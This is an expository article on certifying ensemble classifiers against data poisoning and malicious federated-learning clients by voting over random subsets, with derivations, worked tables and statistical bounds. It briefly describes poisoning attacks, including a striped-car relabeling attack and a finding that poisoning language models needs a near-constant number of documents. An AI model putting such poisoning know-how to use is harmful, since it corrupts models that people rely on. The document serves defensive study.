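# Random subset sampling for certifying the predictions of ensemble classifiers

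## Ensembles that vote over subsets, and why their votes must be sampled

Random subset sampling is a way to prove that a classifier will keep its prediction even if an attacker has tampered with a limited part of its data. It applies to ensembles, which combine many models and return the label that most of them predict. Each model trains on a small random subset of the data, so an attacker who controls a few items can affect only some of the models. Counting those models gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within that limit.

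*Federated learning* lets, say, 1,000 phones jointly train a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list (for example, labeling a handwritten digit as a 7). A server sends the current model to the phones. Each phone adjusts the model to its own data and returns only the adjustment, so the owner's data stays on the phone. The server then combines the adjustments into a new shared model for the next round. One commercial use, cited by Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, is Google's next-word prediction on the Android keyboard.

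Suppose a few of the phones are malicious. The attacker may have taken over real phones or, as Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suggest in *FLCert*, simulated many fake ones on a single powerful computer. These phones can carry out *data poisoning*: they change, delete or add training examples so that the finished model makes errors the attacker wants. They can also ignore the data and send the server a doctored adjustment. In one known attack, the attacker relabels cars with certain stripes as birds, then scales up the adjustment until the shared model labels any such car a bird.

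Servers can combine adjustments using Byzantine-robust rules, which damp or discard outliers and so limit how far malicious phones can shift the model's parameters. The predicted label can still change within that limit, and Cao and colleagues point to attacks that substantially cut the accuracy of such models. Plain averaging offers no protection, since a single phone can send an adjustment large enough to move the average anywhere.

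In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of malicious documents, however large the dataset. Those models are far larger than any in the experiments below, and the result is not a test of voting ensembles. It does suggest that small numbers of attackers deserve attention and that a useful guarantee should be stated as a number of tampered items, which is the kind of guarantee subset voting gives.

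### One vote per subset

Cao, Jia and Gong's remedy is to train many models instead of one. The server draws ten of the 1,000 phones at random, runs ordinary federated learning among those ten, and keeps the resulting model. It repeats this many times, with a new random draw each time. To classify an image, it collects one prediction from each model and returns the most frequent label. This is called majority voting, although the winning label only needs more votes than any other label, not more than half. When the random draws pick training examples instead of phones, the procedure is called *bagging*, short for bootstrap aggregating.

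A *member* is one of the n things from which subsets are drawn: a training example, a client such as a phone, or a part of an input such as a pixel or a word. The same reasoning applies to all of them. A *subset* is a set of k members drawn at random from the n, and each subset produces one vote. If the members are clients or training examples, the vote comes from a *sub-model*, a model trained on that subset alone. If they are parts of an input, one model classifies many partial copies of the same input, so no new training is needed.

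The *label probability* of a label is the share of all possible subsets that vote for it. The top label, y, has label probability p_y, and the runner-up, z, has p_z. A subset drawn at random therefore votes for y with probability p_y. For this to hold exactly, the same subset must always give the same vote. Neural-network training involves chance, so *FLCert* fixes the random seed to make each sub-model reproducible. For bagging, one can also leave the training random and let the probability cover both the choice of subset and the training.

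The *ideal ensemble* takes a majority vote over all possible subsets. The guarantee applies to this ensemble, although it is rarely built. For a given test input, the *certified size* m* is the largest number of malicious members for which the ideal ensemble's label provably stays the same, whatever those members do. It varies by input and grows with the margin between p_y and p_z. Because an unchanged label can still be wrong, researchers evaluate a whole test set by *certified accuracy at m*, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and that have a certified size of at least m.

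The protection comes from the subsets that leave out the malicious member. Suppose there are five members, A, B, C, D and E, of which E is malicious, and each subset contains three members. Of the ten possible subsets, four leave out E (ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD). The sub-models for those four are the same whether or not E is honest, so E cannot change their votes. The other six (ABE, ACE, ADE, BCE, BDE and CDE) include E, and a cautious analyst has to assume that E controls all six.

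Because E can change six of the ten votes, even a unanimous vote could become a 4–6 defeat, so the certified size is zero. With subsets of two, E belongs to only four of the ten pairs, and a unanimous vote can fall no further than 6–4. One malicious member therefore can't change the label, but two could, because together they belong to seven of the ten pairs.

Each member belongs to a share k/n of the subsets. For the phones that is 10 in 1,000, or one percent, and twenty malicious phones reach about 18 percent of the subsets. A label with a large enough lead still wins if all those votes change. Cao and colleagues tested this case on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with its 60,000 training images spread over 1,000 simulated clients. With 500 sub-models and subsets of ten, certified accuracy was 88 percent at 20 malicious clients, at a confidence level of 99.9 percent,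 and fell to zero at 61. The single shared model had a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client. It was more accurate than the ensemble when there was no attacker, because each sub-model learns from only ten clients' data.

### Where the idea came from

Bagging began as a way to improve accuracy. Breiman's *Bagging Predictors* (1996) drew repeated random samples from a dataset, grew a decision tree on each and let the trees vote, which cut the error rate on his test sets by between 6 and 77 percent. Biggio and colleagues proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning in 2011, but they did not prove that it worked. Breiman's version could not have supported a useful certificate of this kind, because he drew samples as large as the original dataset, with repeats allowed. In a large dataset, any given example then lands in about 63 percent of the samples, so one poisoned example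 could affect most of the votes. The certified version works because it makes the sample size k far smaller than the dataset size n.

The proof came through research on a different problem, in which attackers alter the input at prediction time. *Randomised smoothing* takes a majority vote of a classifier's predictions on many randomly noised copies of the input. The margin of the vote determines a distance within which no change to the input can alter the winning label.

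Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise, meaning that nobody can certify a larger distance from the vote shares alone. They credit Lecuyer and colleagues with the first provable version and mention a similar but unproven method that Cao and Gong published in 2017. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists randomized smoothing among three classes of defence against altered inputs that have proven resilient, though it also notes that the technique reduces accuracy.

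The mathematics of randomized smoothing also allows noise to be added to the training set instead of a test image. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) does this by treating training and prediction together as one function, with the training set among its inputs. Rosenfeld flipped training labels at random and obtained certificates against attackers who flip labels. Each noisy copy of the dataset normally requires training a new classifier, and a meaningful bound takes thousands of them. Rosenfeld avoided this retraining by using a simple classifier with a formula for its predictions.

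In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) used another kind of noise, the random choice of which examples to train on. Unlike flipping labels, this covers attackers who insert or delete examples as well as those who modify them. Each sub-model also takes less compute to train because it uses only a few examples. On MNIST, with 1,000 sub-models trained on 100 examples each, they certified 91.1 percent accuracy against 100 arbitrarily poisoned training examples.

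They also compared bagging with earlier certified defences on an easier task, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, after tuning the methods to similar certified accuracy with no poisoning. With 50 poisoned examples, bagging kept a certified accuracy of 96.95 percent, while the others fell to zero. Part of the gap arises because the earlier smoothing methods certify against a number of altered features and labels, and completely changing one MNIST image and its label counts as 785 alterations.

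A bagging certificate covers only a limited number of poisoned examples, so it does not apply directly to the 1,000 phones, where one malicious phone can poison every example it holds. The paper on federated learning therefore samples whole clients, so that a phone counts once however much of its data is false. The same three authors wrote both papers, using nearly the same argument.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call training on partitions or random samples, followed by a majority vote, the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. Their framework treats bagging as one of several forms of randomised smoothing and recovers a number of earlier certificates as special cases. Among ensembles that use subsets of the input, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) lists certified defences and methods that protect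 language models from jailbreaking prompts.

### Too many subsets to count

Subset voting shares a drawback with randomised smoothing, which is that label probabilities must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues could not compute exactly how often a neural network returns each label under noise, so they estimated it from random draws. Certifying a subset vote takes two steps. The first is to find the label probabilities p_y and p_z, or at least a lower bound on p_y and an upper bound on p_z. The second is to turn those numbers into a certified size, using an inequality that compares the gap between them to the share of subsets that m malicious members can reach. The second step is exact arithmetic and takes almost no time, so the first accounts for nearly all the computation and all the sampling error.

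In principle one could find them exactly by training a sub-model on every subset. The number of subsets of k members out of n is n!/(k!(n−k)!), which grows quickly:

| Members (n) | Subset size (k) | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 30 | 2 | 435 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 |
| 100 | 10 | about 1.73 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 2.6 × 10²³ |

The example of 30 members and pairs comes from Cao and colleagues, who used smartphone sensor readings from 30 people to train a classifier to distinguish walking, sitting, standing and three other activities. They usually trained 500 sub-models, but only 435 pairs exist, so they could train one for every pair and obtain a certificate with no sampling error. Raising k from 2 to 4 made the number of subsets far larger than 500. For the 1,000 phones, a server that trained a million sub-models every second would need more than eight billion years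 to train them all.

Those counts assume that no member appears twice in a subset. Jia, Cao and Gong sample *with replacement*, as Breiman did, so the same training example can appear more than once, and they treat each subset as an ordered list. There are n^k such lists. Five members give 125 lists of three, of which 64 leave out E. MNIST, with 60,000 examples and their default k of 30, gives about 2 × 10¹⁴³.

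The remaining option is to draw N subsets at random, train a sub-model on each, and count the votes. The count for the top label gives a lower bound on p_y by the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from a number of successes. N was 500 for the phones and 1,000 for MNIST bagging, a tiny fraction of the possible subsets in both cases.

With 500 draws of ten, each phone takes part in five sub-models on average, and about seven of the 1,000 phones are expected to take part in none. Cao and colleagues observe in *FLCert* that the probabilistic guarantee still holds. It applies to the ideal ensemble, in which every phone belongs to exactly one percent of the subsets. The 500 sub-models are used only to estimate how that ensemble would vote.

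## How label probabilities become a certified number of malicious members

Suppose for now that a server has the exact values of p_y and p_z for a test input. To turn them into a certified number of malicious members, it also needs the number of votes that m malicious members could change. For subsets drawn without replacement, as with the 1,000 phones, Cao and colleagues find this by counting subsets. Bagging needs a slightly longer argument because an attacker can also change the size of the dataset.

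### Counting the votes an attacker can reach

Write C(n,k) for the number of subsets of k members out of n. A subset avoids every malicious member if all k of its members come from the n − m honest ones, and there are C(n−m,k) subsets like that. Their votes cannot change. The attacker reaches all the others, which make up a share of

1 − C(n−m,k)/C(n,k).

In the worst case, every subset in that share voted for y before the attack and votes for z after it. Each switch takes one vote from y and gives one to z, so it cuts the lead by two. The label therefore holds as long as

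p_y − p_z > 2 − 2·C(n−m,k)/C(n,k),

and the certified size m* is the largest m for which this is true. The server can find it by trying m = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the inequality fails.

Checking only the runner-up, z, is enough because any third label starts with no more votes than z and can gain no more from the attack. The server also doesn't need to identify the malicious members. In the ideal ensemble, the number of subsets containing at least one malicious member depends only on m, so the inequality covers every group of m members.

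If 20 of 1,000 phones are malicious and each subset has ten phones, 18.4 percent of the subsets contain at least one malicious phone, so y needs a lead of more than 36.7 percentage points. If z gets all the votes that y does not, y needs about 68.4 percent of the votes.

The lead is at most 100 points, so an attacker who reaches half of the subsets can overturn or tie even a unanimous vote. With these phones, 66 malicious members reach just under half of the subsets and 67 reach just over half, so no input can have a certified size above 66, however good the sub-models are.

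### An ensemble small enough to count in full

The activity-recognition experiment has 30 people as clients and uses all 435 pairs of them, so it illustrates the inequality without sampling. One malicious client belongs to 29 pairs. A second adds only 28, because the two share a pair, and each further client adds one fewer than the last.

| Malicious clients (m) | Pairs without any of them | Pairs they reach | Votes y needs if z gets all the others |
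|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 435 | 0 | 218 |
| 1 | 406 | 29 | 247 |
| 2 | 378 | 57 | 275 |
| 4 | 325 | 110 | 328 |
| 6 | 276 | 159 | 377 |
| 7 | 253 | 182 | 400 |
| 8 | 231 | 204 | 422 |
| 9 | 210 | 225 | 443 (impossible) |

A unanimous vote for y has a certified size of 8. With eight malicious clients, 231 of the 435 pairs are still clean, so y wins by at least 231 to 204. A ninth malicious client reduces the number of clean pairs to 210, and y can then lose by 210 to 225. This fits Cao and colleagues' published result, in which certified accuracy falls to zero at nine malicious clients, or 30 percent of the participants. A certified size of 8 requires a nearly unanimous vote, though. If 20 of the 435 sub-models vote for z, the certified size is 7.

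### Using bounds instead of exact probabilities

When there are too many subsets to count, the server replaces the exact probabilities in the inequality with its lower bound on p_y and its upper bound on p_z. If these bounds are correct, the gap between them is never larger than the true gap, so any m that satisfies the inequality with the bounds also satisfies it with the exact probabilities, and the certificate is valid.

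Estimating the label probabilities from a sample lowers the certified size. When every possible sub-model of the 1,000-phone ensemble is known to vote for y on an image, the certified size is 66. When only 500 sub-models are sampled and all of them vote for y, the confidence level Cao and colleagues chose for their 10,000 test images supports only the conclusion that p_y is at least about 0.968. Setting the upper bound on p_z to the remaining 0.032 gives a certified size of 60. No image can have a larger certified size in this experiment, so their certified accuracy reaches zero at 61.

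Cao and colleagues recover a little of this loss by rounding. If each subset always gives the same vote, p_y must be a whole number of votes divided by C(n,k), and so must p_z. A lower bound that falls between two possible values can move up to the next one, and an upper bound can move down. With ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, the full condition is

⌈lower bound on p_y × C(n,k)⌉/C(n,k) − ⌊upper bound on p_z × C(n,k)⌋/C(n,k) > 2 − 2·C(n−m,k)/C(n,k).

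Suppose the server had trained only some of the 435 pairs and obtained a lower bound of 0.918 for label y and an upper bound of 0.082 for label z. Out of 435 votes, these bounds equal 399.33 and 35.67, a lead of 363.66. Seven malicious clients can erase a lead of 364, so the certified size is 6. But vote counts are whole numbers, so y must have at least 400 votes and z at most 35. The lead is therefore at least 365, which raises the certified size to 7.

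Rounding matters only when there are few possible subsets. When each subset has ten of 1,000 phones, one vote is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ of the total, so rounding to the nearest vote has no practical effect.

### What the tightness theorem leaves open

The worst case seems very pessimistic, because it gives the attacker complete control of every sub-model that includes at least one malicious phone and assumes that all of those sub-models had been voting for y. One might hope that a cleverer proof could certify a larger number of malicious phones.

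Cao and colleagues prove that no number larger than m* can be certified from the two bounds alone, without assumptions about how the sub-models learn. Their theorem applies when the bounds add up to at most 1. In that case, for any set of more than m* malicious clients, some learning algorithm fits the bounds and makes the ensemble either change its label or tie. The proof constructs such an algorithm. When y has a strong majority, the sub-models trained on subsets containing a malicious client all vote for y before the attack and for z after it. The votes on the clean subsets are distributed so that the totals match the bounds. No sensible training method would behave like this, but the certificate includes no assumption that would exclude it.

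A better certificate therefore has to use more information, such as how the learning algorithm works. If a group of ten phones combines adjustments with a Byzantine-robust rule, one malicious phone may well be unable to control the group's vote, but the certificate is computed as if it could. *FLCert* lists this as a limitation and suggests that knowledge of the task or the algorithm could lead to stronger guarantees.

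Another source is the pattern of votes. Suppose an ensemble has six members, and 12 of the 15 possible pairs vote for y while three vote for z. Each member belongs to five pairs, so one malicious member could cut y's lead by ten votes by switching all five from y to z. The lead is nine, so the certified size is zero.

But suppose that the three votes for z came from AB, CD and EF. Every member then belongs to exactly one pair that already votes for z, so it can switch only four votes. If any one member attacks, y still wins 8–7. If the three votes had come from BC, BD and CD instead, A could switch all five of its pairs, and z would win 8–7. The totals are 12 and three in both cases, so a certificate based only on totals has to allow for the second case.

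*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the list of subsets that were actually drawn and the vote of each sub-model to search for the set of training examples whose poisoning would change the most predictions. It still assumes that an attacker controls every sub-model it reaches. For a single test input, the search gives the exact worst case under that assumption.

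The gain is greater over a whole test set, because the attacker has to use the same poisoned training examples against every input. If ten inputs are each vulnerable to some poisoned example, certifying them separately counts all ten as lost, even though there may be no single example that breaks them all.

Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so computation time can grow exponentially with the number of test inputs. Chen and colleagues split the test set into small batches and add up the worst result for each, which gives a weaker but valid guarantee in much less time. The guarantee applies to the particular sub-models that someone trained rather than to the ideal ensemble. Random draws include some examples more often than others, and an attacker can choose to poison those. Once a set of poisoned examples affects more than half of the sub-models, the collective guarantee is zero.

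### Bagging and datasets that change size

With phones, the number of clients stays at n, and m of them are malicious. An attacker on a training set can also delete or insert examples, which changes the number of possible subsets. If an attacker adds a sixth example to a dataset of five, the number of possible lists of three rises from 125 to 216. The original lists still exist, but each has probability 1/216 instead of 1/125, so it isn't enough to count the lists the attacker has affected.

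Jia and colleagues handle this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart. Here, one distribution is of lists drawn from the clean dataset, and the other is of lists drawn from the poisoned dataset. Among all collections of lists with a given probability under the clean dataset, the lemma identifies the one whose probability drops the most under the poisoned dataset. In the worst case, that collection is the set of lists that vote for y.

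Lists that contain a deleted or altered example can occur only before the attack, so y loses all of its votes there. Lists that contain an inserted or altered example can occur only after the attack, and the worst case gives all of those to z. The remaining lists contain only examples that both datasets share. Their votes stay the same, but their probability changes by a factor of (n/n′)^k, where n′ is the size of the poisoned dataset. Putting these together, y still wins if

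p_y − p_z > 1 + (n′/n)^k − 2·((max(n, n′) − m)/n)^k.

The defender does not know n′, which can be anything from n − m to n + m. The certified size is therefore the largest m for which the inequality holds at every n′ in that range. Jia and colleagues solve this optimisation problem using a binary search over m and a formula for the worst n′.

If the attacker can use only one kind of change, n′ is fixed and the certified size can be calculated directly. It is the largest whole number below the expression in the table, where g is the lead, or in practice the lower bound on p_y minus the upper bound on p_z. The last column gives the result for MNIST, with 60,000 training examples, lists of 30 and a lead of 0.9.

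| Attack | m must be less than | Certified size on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Modify examples | n·(1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/k)) | 1,183 |
| Insert examples | n·((1 + g)^(1/k) − 1) | 1,297 |
| Delete examples | n·(1 − (1 − g)^(1/k)) | 4,432 |

Deletion is the easiest attack to withstand because it creates no new lists. The attacker can remove votes for y but can't add any for z. A unanimous vote survives any deletion that leaves at least one example, since every remaining list still votes for y. Insertion adds votes for z but leaves all of y's original lists in place, with a smaller share of the total. Modification is the hardest to withstand because it removes votes for y and adds votes for z, like deleting one example and inserting another.

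When Jia and colleagues plotted certified accuracy for each kind of attack, the curve for modification coincided with the curve for attackers who may combine all three kinds. The curves coincide because, by the formula for the worst n′, the worst case for the certificate is a dataset of unchanged size whenever m is small enough to certify. The modification formula therefore also gives the certified size against mixed attacks.

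When n′ equals n, the condition becomes p_y − p_z > 2 − 2·(1 − m/n)^k. This is the same inequality as for phones, except that the share of clean lists is (1 − m/n)^k instead of C(n−m,k)/C(n,k). The share is slightly larger here because a list with repeats contains fewer distinct examples, so it is less likely to include a poisoned one.

In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) compared both ways of drawing with a third, in which every example enters the subset independently with probability k/n. With 13,007 examples and an average subset size of ten, independent selection needed the smallest lead and drawing without replacement the largest. With 50,000 examples and subsets of 1,000, all three needed almost the same lead, so the most convenient method can be used.

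Bagging has its own tightness theorem, which again assumes nothing about the learning algorithm. It adds the condition that any leftover votes can be divided among the other labels without any label's share exceeding the upper bound on p_z. This condition always holds when the upper bound is one minus the lower bound.

Jia and colleagues' theorem also excludes rounding errors by rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. This caution makes sense for a method that permits random training, because p_y need not be a multiple of 1/n^k if the same list can produce different votes. Chen and colleagues drop the rounding and describe their certificate as tighter. It is, but by at most 2/n^k, which is negligible for a dataset the size of MNIST.

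### Choosing the subset size

The subset size k affects both sides of the inequality. A sub-model that learns from more members is usually more accurate, so more sub-models agree on the right label and the lead grows. But larger subsets are also more likely to include a malicious member, which increases the lead required. With 20 malicious phones among 1,000, subsets of ten require a lead of 37 percentage points. Doubling the subset size to 20 raises the required lead to 67 points, so it helps against this attack only if the extra data widens the actual lead by more than about 30 points.

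The maximum number of malicious members that can be certified is roughly inversely proportional to the subset size k. With 1,000 phones, a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against up to 292 malicious phones for subsets of two, 66 for subsets of ten and 13 for subsets of 50. In the MNIST experiment, where each phone holds about 60 images, these subsets contain roughly 120, 600 and 3,000 images.

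In experiments with phones and with bagging, a larger k improves accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy falls to zero at a smaller number of malicious members. No single k is best for every m, so the operator has to decide how many malicious members to plan for.

Ensembles can certify fewer poisoned examples on harder tasks. Jia and colleagues used lists of 30 examples for MNIST but 500 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. At those settings, a unanimous ideal ensemble could certify at most 1,370 poisoned examples on MNIST (2.3 percent of the dataset) and 69 on CIFAR-10 (0.14 percent).

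Very small subsets may contain few or no examples of some labels. Chen and colleagues found that sub-models then tend to predict whichever label is most common in their own subset. Because different subsets have different common labels, the votes scatter and the lead shrinks. Chen and colleagues counter this by rebalancing the labels during training.

Federated learning makes the imbalance worse when each client holds mostly one kind of data. Cao and colleagues tested this by assigning a larger share of each digit to a particular group of clients. Certified accuracy fell, but it was still 83 percent with heavily skewed data and ten malicious clients.

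The most useful way to ease the trade-off is to improve the sub-models without increasing k. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, to extract features from the images. Each sub-model then only had to learn to classify those features, and with lists of just 100 examples, certified accuracy rose significantly. The certificate assumes that nobody poisoned the pretrained network, since every sub-model shares it and an attacker who tampered with it could affect every vote.

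Known clean data can serve the same purpose. If an operator trusts some of the training examples, Chen and colleagues draw the random subsets only from the rest and add the trusted examples to every subset. Each sub-model then learns from more data but still sees only k untrusted examples.

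## Estimating the label and its probability bounds from N sampled subsets

Nobody can train a sub-model for each of the 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of the 1,000 phones, so the server estimates the predicted label and the probability bounds from a few hundred votes. It accepts a small probability, *alpha*, that the sampling produces a wrong certificate, so its confidence level is 1 − alpha. Cao and colleagues use the following procedure, and the one for bagging is nearly the same.

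1. Draw N subsets of k members at random, each draw independent of the others.
2. Train one sub-model on each subset.
3. Collect the N votes on a test input and count them for each label.
4. Take the label with the most votes as y. If two labels tie for first place, pick one of them at random.
5. Compute a lower bound on p_y and an upper bound on p_z from the counts.
6. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, find the largest m that satisfies the inequality and return y with that certified size. Otherwise *abstain*, which means returning neither a label nor a size.

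The server runs the first two steps once and the other four for every test input. A tie in step 4 never leads to a certificate, because the bounds cannot separate two labels with equal counts.

The activity-recognition ensemble has 30 people and 435 pairs, few enough to check the procedure against a full count. Suppose the server trains on ten randomly drawn pairs and sets alpha to 5 percent for a single test input. It uses 1 minus the lower bound on p_y as the upper bound on p_z.

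| Votes for y out of 10 | Lower bound on p_y | Upper bound on p_z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.259 | certified size 3 |
| 9 | 0.606 | 0.394 | certified size 1 |
| 8 | 0.493 | 0.507 | abstain |
| 7 | 0.393 | 0.607 | abstain |

A unanimous vote of all 435 pairs gives a certified size of 8, but a unanimous sample of ten pairs gives only 3, because ten votes are too few to rule out that a quarter of the pairs would vote for something else. If y gets eight of the ten votes, the server abstains because it cannot rule out that another label would win the full count.

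Certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error, even if the most frequent label was correct. Cao and colleagues point out in *FLCert* that certified accuracy at zero malicious clients can therefore differ from the ordinary accuracy of the sampled vote.

### Why overlapping subsets give independent votes

The bounds depend on the count for y having a *binomial* distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p_y. This requires the votes to be independent and each to have the same probability of being for y.

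The votes are independent even though the sub-models share training data. With subsets of ten phones out of 1,000, about one pair of subsets in ten has a phone in common. Suppose every possible subset is on a list, next to the vote it would cast on this test input. The server draws a subset by picking a line at random, and each pick has probability p_y of showing y, whatever lines came up before. Overlap affects the votes on the list, since similar subsets tend to vote alike, but it doesn't affect how the server picks from it.

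The server must also allow the same subset to be drawn more than once and count its vote each time. If it discarded repeats and drew again, later votes would depend on earlier ones. "Without replacement" only means that no member appears twice within a subset. With 1,000 phones, a repeated subset practically never happens, but ten draws from the 435 pairs contain a repeat about 10 percent of the time.

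Training can also be random, for instance through a neural network's initial weights or the random distortions that Jia and colleagues apply to training images. In bagging, p_y averages over this randomness too, so the count remains binomial as long as each sub-model trains with independent randomness. The certificate still holds because a sub-model trained on a subset without poisoned examples has the same probability of voting for each label before and after the attack.

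*FLCert* fixes the seed, the number from which a computer generates its pseudo-random choices, so each line on the list has exactly one label. The certificate then applies to the ideal ensemble for that seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated an MNIST experiment with 50 seeds, certified accuracy varied little.

*FLCert* used the same seed for all sub-models, although it also permits a different fixed seed for each. If the first draw always uses one seed and the second draw another, the votes come from different lists, and p_y may change between draws, in which case the count is no longer exactly binomial. Tying the seed to the subset avoids this problem, as does choosing a new random seed for every draw, as in bagging.

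### The Clopper–Pearson lower bound

If y receives x of the N votes, x/N is a natural estimate of p_y, but it may be too high by luck. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the smallest value of p_y at which a count of x or more would still have a probability above alpha. For any smaller value, a count this high would be too unlikely to accept as luck. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, writes the definition as

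lower bound = inf{p : P(Bin(N, p) ≥ x) > alpha},

where Bin(N, p) is the number of heads in N tosses of a coin with probability p, and inf means the lower end of the set.

The lower bound is easiest to work out when the vote is unanimous. If each vote is for y with probability p, all N are for y with probability p^N. Setting p^N equal to alpha and solving for p gives a lower bound of alpha^(1/N). For ten votes and an alpha of 5 percent, the bound is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.741.

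With one dissenting vote, the probability of nine or more votes for y is p¹⁰ + 10·p⁹·(1 − p). This probability reaches 5 percent at p = 0.606, the value in the second line of the table.

The bound is wrong when it is above the true p_y. By definition, this has probability at most alpha. For example, if p_y is 0.6 and alpha is 5 percent, the bound from ten votes is above 0.6 only when y gets nine or ten of them, which has probability 4.6 percent. For any p_y, the bound is too high only when the vote count is in a range whose total probability is at most alpha.

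For other counts, solving the equation by hand is tedious, but there is a standard formula:

lower bound = Beta(alpha; x, N − x + 1).

This is the alpha-quantile of a beta distribution with shape parameters x and N − x + 1, meaning the value that a quantity with this distribution falls below with probability alpha.

The beta distribution appears when each coin toss is replaced by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which counts as a vote for y if it is below p. Among N such numbers, there are at least x votes exactly when the xth smallest is below p. The xth smallest has the beta distribution with these two parameters, so its probability of being below p equals the probability of at least x votes. The quantile is the p at which this probability equals alpha, and statistical software computes it directly. If y has no votes, the lower bound is zero.

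The bound uses no approximation, so it is valid for every N, but it is conservative. Ten votes can produce only 11 different counts, and therefore only 11 different bounds, none above 0.741. If p_y is 0.8, the bound can never be wrong, although the method permits an error 5 percent of the time. Voráček notes that no deterministic method gives tighter bounds, though adding randomness to the bound itself can tighten them.

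### Two ways to bound the runner-up

The simplest upper bound on p_z is 1 minus the lower bound on p_y. The label probabilities add up to 1, so no other label's probability can exceed 1 − p_y. If the lower bound is correct, the upper bound is too, so the upper bound adds no further chance of error. In *FLCert*, Cao and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing this upper bound.

It also groups all the other labels together, so the server can certify y only if the lower bound on y's probability is above one half. This wastes information when the other votes are split among several labels. Suppose 1,000 sub-models cast 450 votes for y, 200 for z, and the other 350 for eight more labels. No other label comes close to y, but the server has to abstain because y has less than half the votes.

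Jia and colleagues instead compute a separate bound for every label, with a method called SimuEM. With c labels, each bound may fail with probability alpha/c. The label with the most votes gets a lower bound, each of the others gets an upper bound, and the highest upper bound is the bound on p_z. In the example, with ten labels and an alpha of 0.001, the lower bound for y is about 0.39 and the upper bound for z is about 0.25. For lists of 30 examples from MNIST, a lead of 0.14 is enough to certify the prediction against more than 140 poisoned examples.

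The server can use the upper bound of the label that came second in the sample, even if the true runner-up came third. The third label's upper bound is no higher, so the second label's bound covers both. Voráček makes this argument for randomised smoothing, where the choice between the two methods also arises. In his test on CIFAR-10 with strong noise, a separate bound for the runner-up raised the average certified distance from 0.50 to 0.61.

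Jia and colleagues also cap the upper bound at 1 minus the lower bound, so that the two can't add up to more than 1. The cap has no effect when both bounds use alpha/c. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for a label with x votes is then 1 minus the lower bound for a label with N − x votes. Since z can get at most the votes that didn't go to y, the two bounds already add up to at most 1.

The printed formula for the upper bound seems to contain a slip. For a label with x votes, it uses shape parameters x and N − x + 1, whereas the Clopper–Pearson definition uses x + 1 and N − x. The printed version gives the correct bound for a label with one vote fewer, so it is too low, which is the unsafe direction. For one vote out of ten and a permitted error of 5 percent, it gives 0.259 instead of 0.394. With 1,000 sub-models the difference is only about 0.001, but implementations should still use the corrected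 parameters.

### Choosing the label and bounding it on the same votes

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee applies to a label chosen before the votes are seen. In the procedure above, the server picks y because it has the most votes and then uses those same votes to bound p_y. A label is more likely to get the most votes when chance has inflated its count, so the bound is more likely to be too high for y than for a label chosen in advance.

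Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter avoid this in randomised smoothing by choosing the label from a small batch of noisy copies and computing the bound from a larger, fresh batch. Because the label is fixed before the second batch is drawn, the bound can use all of alpha. If the first batch gives the wrong label, that label will almost certainly get too few votes in the second, and the procedure abstains. In a subset ensemble, each extra vote requires a training run, rather than the single classification needed for an extra noisy copy.

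Jia and colleagues use all the votes both to choose the label and to compute the bounds, and they divide alpha among the c labels. With probability at least 1 − alpha, the lower bounds for all c labels are correct at once, so the winner's bound is correct whichever label wins. The votes also decide which labels get upper bounds, so covering every outcome by the same argument would strictly require both kinds of bound for each label, with alpha/(2c) for each bound. With ten labels, dividing alpha by 20 instead of ten barely changes the bounds.

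Cao and colleagues use the same votes to choose the label and to bound its probability, and they do not divide alpha among the labels. Their proof begins by applying the Clopper–Pearson guarantee to the winning label as if it had been fixed beforehand. They don't discuss the effect of choosing the label from the votes, and the following calculation is not theirs.

Suppose two labels each have a probability of exactly one half. The server trains ten sub-models and sets alpha to 0.001 for this one input. A unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.001^(1/10), or 0.5012, which is just above one half, so the server issues a certificate. With only nine votes, the lower bound would be below one half and the server would not issue one.

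All ten sub-models vote for the first label with probability 1/1,024, or 0.098 percent, which is within the permitted 0.1 percent. But they are equally likely to all vote for the second label, and the server would then certify that one. The total probability of a certificate is 2/1,024, or 0.195 percent. Every such certificate is wrong, because the ideal ensemble has a tie and no winner, so the error probability is almost twice alpha. (If a rule awards ties to the first label, a certificate of size zero for that label is true, and only larger ones are wrong.)

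The total error probability is at most twice alpha. If y has more than half of the probability, its own bound is wrong with probability at most alpha. All the other labels together have less than half, so the probability that the server certifies any of them is also at most alpha. If no label has more than half, the total is largest when two labels have exactly half each. The excess over alpha shrinks quickly away from a tie. If y has a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, ten sub-models all vote for the other label only about six times in a million.

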